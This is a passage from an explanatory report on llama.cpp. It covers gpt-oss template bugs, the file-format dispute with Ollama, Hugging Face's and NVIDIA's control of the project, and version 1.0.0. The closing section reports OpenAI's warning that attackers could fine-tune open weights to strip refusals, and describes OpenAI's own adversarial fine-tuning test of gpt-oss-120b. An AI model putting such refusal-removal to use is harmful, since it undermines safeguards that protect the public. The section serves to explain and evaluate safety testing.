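Most of the reported problems, as with Gemma 4 later, were in the text going into and out of the model rather than in its computations. To prepare a new message, llama.cpp formats the conversation without the message, formats it again with the message, and keeps whatever is new at the end. But the gpt-oss template closed the model's previous answer with a "return" marker in the first version and an "end" marker in the second. The "return" marker is three characters longer, so llama.cpp cut in the wrong place and removed the first three characters of the marker that opens the next message. The model then received a meaningless fragment of text instead of a special token. The maintainers fixed this on 20 August, in a change listed in llama.cpp's *Commit Graph* (2025).

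Tool use gave people more trouble. OpenAI had published a script for testing whether an engine handles the models' tool calls correctly, and one user reported in the llama.cpp discussion that llama.cpp failed the test. This is a single report, which the user asked others to try to reproduce, but it is believable because several people had problems with tool calls in the coding agents Cline and Roo Code. Another user noticed that llama.cpp's default settings discarded unlikely tokens that OpenAI's recommended settings would have kept.

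Months later, a user of ik_llama.cpp, a separately developed version of llama.cpp, reported in *Has anyone found a solution to the wrong parsing from GPT-OSS models* that the 120b model's answers still contained harmony markers after many attempted fixes. The fault could lie in that version or in the programs connected to it, so the report is weak evidence about llama.cpp itself.

Day-zero support has three conditions: merged code, ready-made files and correct output. gpt-oss clearly met the first. The second mattered less than usual because OpenAI's own download of the larger model, at 60.8 GiB, was barely bigger than the GGUF version. Ordinary chat mostly worked but tool calls were unreliable, so gpt-oss only partly met the third.

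### The dispute with Ollama

Ollama also ran gpt-oss on release day, but with different code. Its developers had long relied on llama.cpp, but by then they were building their own engine on top of ggml. Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss* (2025) says that they partnered with OpenAI, developed new MXFP4 code for that engine, and compared its results with OpenAI's reference implementations.

llama.cpp and Ollama used incompatible gpt-oss files. A GGUF file has a number for each tensor's format, and llama.cpp's gpt-oss files used 39 for MXFP4. Ollama did not recognise that number and stopped with the message "invalid ggml type 39", as shown in an error log indigodaddy shared in *gguf Model Fails to Run Due to Dependency Issues*. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, magicalhippo reported that llama.cpp, in turn, could not load the 20b file downloaded through Ollama.

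A user in kwangtek's thread *ollama load error* reposted an explanation that Gerganov had written on Ollama's GitHub page. Gerganov wrote that Ollama's developers had copied ggml before the release and changed their copy without coordinating with ggml's maintainers. In his view, their version was incompatible with most people's files and "significantly slower and unoptimized", but it had let Ollama announce support on the first day and appear in the major launch posts. He predicted that Ollama would soon drop its changes and adopt ggml's version.

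Ollama replied that it had worked to implement MXFP4 correctly and had validated its version against OpenAI's. It also pointed to a speed test by a member of the public. Gerganov doubted the test because it seemed to show the model getting faster as the text got longer.

In much of this exchange, the two sides addressed different questions. Ollama's comparison with the reference code is a good reason to think that its answers were right, but it doesn't show whether its files worked outside Ollama. The files did not work there, and Gerganov's explanation is specific and fits the error message. His claim about speed is less certain, because he criticised particular parts of Ollama's code without publishing measurements alongside the criticism.

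Ollama may have had a reasonable motive for diverging from llama.cpp. In the same Hacker News discussion, hodgehog11, a researcher who had talked to Ollama's staff at a conference, recalled them complaining that llama.cpp updates sometimes broke older models, which upset their partners. Others replied that Ollama could have shipped an older, tested version of llama.cpp alongside the new one. Secrecy before the launch may also have made it harder for the two teams to agree on a format, though neither gave that as a reason.

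Gerganov's prediction was largely correct. Users in kwangtek's thread reported that llama.cpp-style files worked from Ollama version 0.11.5. In June 2026, Ollama began using llama.cpp to run GGUF models in version 0.30. Ollama reported speeds up to 20% higher on NVIDIA hardware in its announcement, *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), and thanked Gerganov and the llama.cpp maintainers.

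### OpenAI's later open-weight models

In October 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which classify text according to a policy the user writes. They are fine-tuned versions of the August models with the same architecture, so llama.cpp needed no new model code, much as DeepSeek-R1 could run on the code for V3. Their release therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would again give llama.cpp's developers early access to a new architecture.

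## What do developers gain from llama.cpp support, and who controls the project?

Model developers mainly gain support for more kinds of hardware. Once llama.cpp has code for a model's architecture, that code can run on any hardware with a suitable ggml backend, so the developer does not have to write a version for each. ggml-org's *Releases* page for a mid-2026 build lists 21 ready-made versions of the program for macOS, iOS, Windows and Linux, including separate versions for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel graphics processors, Qualcomm's Adreno chips and IBM mainframes.

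The developer also reaches people who have never heard of llama.cpp. *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) lists Ollama, LM Studio and Jan among the applications that use the llama.cpp engine. A smaller project, the R package localLLM, gained support for 38 architectures, including those of Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek V4, when its maintainers moved to an October 2026 build of llama.cpp.

Those 38 had built up over six months because the package had stayed on a build from April. Release-day support reaches an application's users only when its developers update their copy of llama.cpp. Mozilla.ai makes llamafile, which can pack an engine and a model's weights into one executable file. It rebuilt llamafile to make such updates easier, as it explains in *llamafile Reloaded*. In *llamafile v0.10.5*, Mozilla.ai says users who used to wait months for new models should now get them sooner.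 But it offers a tested version of llama.cpp, "not same-hour parity" with the latest code.

### Other engines

Developers also prepare for other engines, because llama.cpp does not suit every use. To produce a token, the machine has to read all of an ordinary dense model's weights from memory. If the model takes 18 GB and the graphics card reads 900 GB per second, one user can get at most 900 ÷ 18 = 50 tokens per second, and the card's processors are idle for much of that time. A company with 20 users can read the weights once and compute a token for each of them, for a maximum of about 1,000 tokens per second in total.

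vLLM and SGLang specialise in this kind of work, usually on data-centre hardware. llama.cpp's server can combine requests as well, but Nguyen, writing on Hugging Face, describes the project's core aim as efficient inference on consumer hardware. For a very large model the server engines matter more, since few people could run it at home. That may be why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has documented release-day support in SGLang but not in llama.cpp.

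MLX is mainly for Apple computers. llama.cpp also runs on Apple chips, through its Metal backend, and LM Studio can use either MLX or llama.cpp. A developer who prepared only an MLX version would miss most people with Windows PCs.

GGUF files are also becoming useful outside llama.cpp. Transformers has been able to open them since May 2024, according to *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum. At first it expanded the weights to full size on loading, so they saved no memory. Since September 2026 it can keep them compressed, starting with Apple's chips and the Qwen3.5 family. Liquid AI's *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF* page gives commands for running the model's GGUF files in llama.cpp or vLLM.

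### How much does llama.cpp support matter to developers?

Developers are inconsistent about advertising llama.cpp support. Qwen's README for Qwen3 and OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss mention llama.cpp. Google's Gemma 3 announcement mentions Ollama and Gemma.cpp but not llama.cpp, and DeepSeek's announcement of V4.1-Flash does not mention it either.

Google's omission of llama.cpp is only weak evidence that it thought the project unimportant. Ollama relied on ggml, and llama.cpp had working code for Gemma 3 on the same day. A company writing for a wide audience may just name the applications its readers are likely to know.

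Developers' actions are better evidence, because they take staff time. Qwen changed the layout of its Qwen3.5 weights to suit llama.cpp, and OpenAI apparently supplied early checkpoints of gpt-oss. Liquid AI publishes GGUF files of its own model instead of leaving the conversion to others.

DeepSeek is the main counterexample, since it apparently left the llama.cpp code for V3 to a volunteer. If a model is interesting enough, its developer can expect someone to write the code for free, but not by a particular date.

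Nobody seems to have published a count of llama.cpp's users. llama.cpp's official website advertises "no telemetry", meaning that the program does not report its use to the developers, so they probably could not produce one. The available figures measure other things:

- In August 2026 the project had about 123,500 stars on GitHub. A star is a bookmark, and people can add one without ever running the program.
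- Unsloth counted over 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days. One person may download several sizes, automated systems download files too, and the files also work in other engines.
- Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to NVIDIA. They share models, datasets and applications of every kind, and many of them may never run a model locally.

The download counts are hard to reconcile. The Korean forum post gives Hugging Face's total for all GGUF downloads only as "millions", yet Unsloth reports millions for one model family in less than a week. Hugging Face may have been speaking loosely, or the two may count downloads differently. Demand for quantized models is clearly large, but these figures don't measure llama.cpp's share of it.

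### Hugging Face takes on the team

llama.cpp has a permissive open-source licence, so anyone may copy the code and develop it separately. Control of the project is mostly control of the official version: who can merge changes, who pays the maintainers, and who provides the machines for testing.

Hugging Face has paid the founding team since ggml.ai joined the company on 20 February 2026. Its announcement, *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026), said that Gerganov and his colleagues would still spend all their time on llama.cpp, with "full autonomy and leadership" over its technical direction and community. Hugging Face already employed two core contributors, Nguyen and Aleksander Grygier, who maintains the web interface. Nguyen expected the company to take over legal, financial, hiring and marketing work and to simplify the talks that precede a model's release.

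Hugging Face also wanted to make it almost "single-click" to bring a new model from Transformers to llama.cpp. Willison thought models might then work with ggml software from the start, which he called a potential "big win". The announcement does not explain how the transfer would work.

A tool could plausibly rename the tensors and translate the Transformers code into a ggml graph if ggml already had every operation the model used. It would not have added the operations ggml lacked for Qwen3-Next or fixed Gemma 4's chat templates. Even Qwen4, in December, needed some model-specific additions to llama.cpp.

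Some people distrusted the merger. One commenter under the announcement compared llama.cpp to Trixbox, PC-BSD and FreeNAS, earlier open-source projects that, in the commenter's view, had suffered after companies acquired them. Another predicted that users would one day need a Hugging Face login to quantize a model. Neither commenter pointed to a restriction that Hugging Face had already imposed. Willison was more optimistic because he thought the company had looked after Transformers well.

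### NVIDIA agrees to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, less than seven months after the merger, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price includes about $11.9 billion in cash for shareholders and up to $1 billion in equity to keep employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of NVIDIA's regulatory filing.

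NVIDIA expects the Hugging Face deal to close in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. On 28 October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and the department declined to comment.

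The main worry among llama.cpp's users is that NVIDIA may not keep supporting work that helps its competitors. Improvements to the Metal and Vulkan backends, for example, make it easier to run models without an NVIDIA card.

Gerganov responded on X that llama.cpp would remain hardware-agnostic and that development of all its backends would continue as usual. He added that NVIDIA's engineers had contributed code for more than a year and that the company had provided hardware for development and testing. NVIDIA's chief executive made a broader commitment in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), writing that Hugging Face would continue to support "multi-cloud and multi-accelerator development and deployment" and that nobody would need NVIDIA's chips to use the platform.

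Huang's commitment covers Hugging Face as a whole and does not mention llama.cpp. Neither he nor Gerganov promised that new models would run equally soon, or equally fast, on every company's hardware. NVIDIA could keep the commitment and still gain an advantage by funding more work on CUDA than anyone funds on the other backends.

That would be hard to distinguish from the delays that already happen. SYCL lagged behind the other main backends on gpt-oss long before NVIDIA agreed to the deal, and NVIDIA's own CUDA backend lagged on Qwen3-Next. Recording how long each backend takes to gain each new operation could show whether the gaps widen after the deal closes.

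Other chipmakers can also protect their interests. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), AMD, Qualcomm, Arm, IBM and Intel provide hardware support to the project alongside NVIDIA. They could pay engineers to maintain their backends. If the project's maintainers refused the code, the companies could publish a separate version, as users have already done with ik_llama.cpp.

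A separate version would not automatically get early access to unreleased models, though, and the deal could affect release-day support most through that access. Under the February arrangement, Hugging Face is the single point of contact for model developers. Once the deal closes, a developer that goes through Hugging Face would be sharing its plans with a subsidiary of NVIDIA, which has released more than 500 models of its own. Google, which makes both AI chips and models, might be especially reluctant to do that.

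Not every developer will object to working with another company before a launch, since OpenAI worked with NVIDIA before launching gpt-oss. A developer that does object could write the llama.cpp code itself and submit it publicly shortly before the release, as happened with Qwen3.5.

### What version 1.0.0 promises

The maintainers released version 1.0.0 of both llama.cpp and ggml on 13 November 2026. Bevenius, Gerganov and a third colleague announced the releases in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026). Until then, llama.cpp's releases had build numbers such as b8637, and application developers could not tell from the number whether an update would break their programs. The maintainers now promise to raise the first part of the version number whenever they make an incompatible change to the interfaces that applications use.

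The promise covers both source code and compiled code. If the maintainers rename a function, for example, an application that calls it will no longer compile. If they insert a field into a data structure, the application may still compile, but a copy compiled earlier will read data from the wrong place and may crash. Either change would require a new major version.

ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* notes for ggml give a real example: the maintainers removed public functions that they had already marked as deprecated, or due for removal. Version 1.1.0 of llama.cpp, two weeks later, made a gentler change. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026) reports that it deprecated the `llama_batch` interface, through which applications pass tokens to a model, and introduced a replacement. Deprecated code normally keeps working for a time, so the first number could stay at 1.

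Version 1.1.1 then added support for Qwen4 and two other new models, Amazon-FMR and clef-omni. If the maintainers keep adding models in such small updates, application developers should be able to offer them sooner and worry less about having to rewrite their own code. They would still be wise to test each update, since Local Model Watch also mentions changes to the programming interface and batch processing in 1.1.1.

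The maintainers have promised to label incompatible changes, but not to make fewer of them. The version number also doesn't reflect the quality of a model's answers. An update could leave every function in place and still make an older model perform worse, which is closer to what Ollama's staff reportedly complained about. More testing would help with that, and EconoTimes reports that the team is expanding its automated checks, partly on Hugging Face's computing services. This makes the project more reliable for its users, but also more dependent on Hugging Face, its owner.

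### Open weights and misuse

A developer cannot recall weights that other people have already copied. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals or make them better at causing harm. OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access, which it can do with a model that runs only on its own servers.

OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself before the release, fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of risk in its safety framework. It also found that existing open-weight models came close to the fine-tuned version on most of its biology tests, so the release would not greatly extend what such models could do. A more capable model would need new tests.

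Most of this risk comes from publishing the weights, whether or not llama.cpp can run them. An attacker could rent a server and use Transformers or vLLM, and would probably do the fine-tuning with PyTorch tools. llama.cpp lets more people run the model on their own computers, where no company can monitor what they ask or cut them off. Release-day support lets them start days or months sooner, if DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next are a guide.

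A developer that withheld early access might gain a similar delay, but the weights would be just as widely usable once a volunteer finished the code. The delay would also hold back researchers who wanted to test the model's safety on their own machines.
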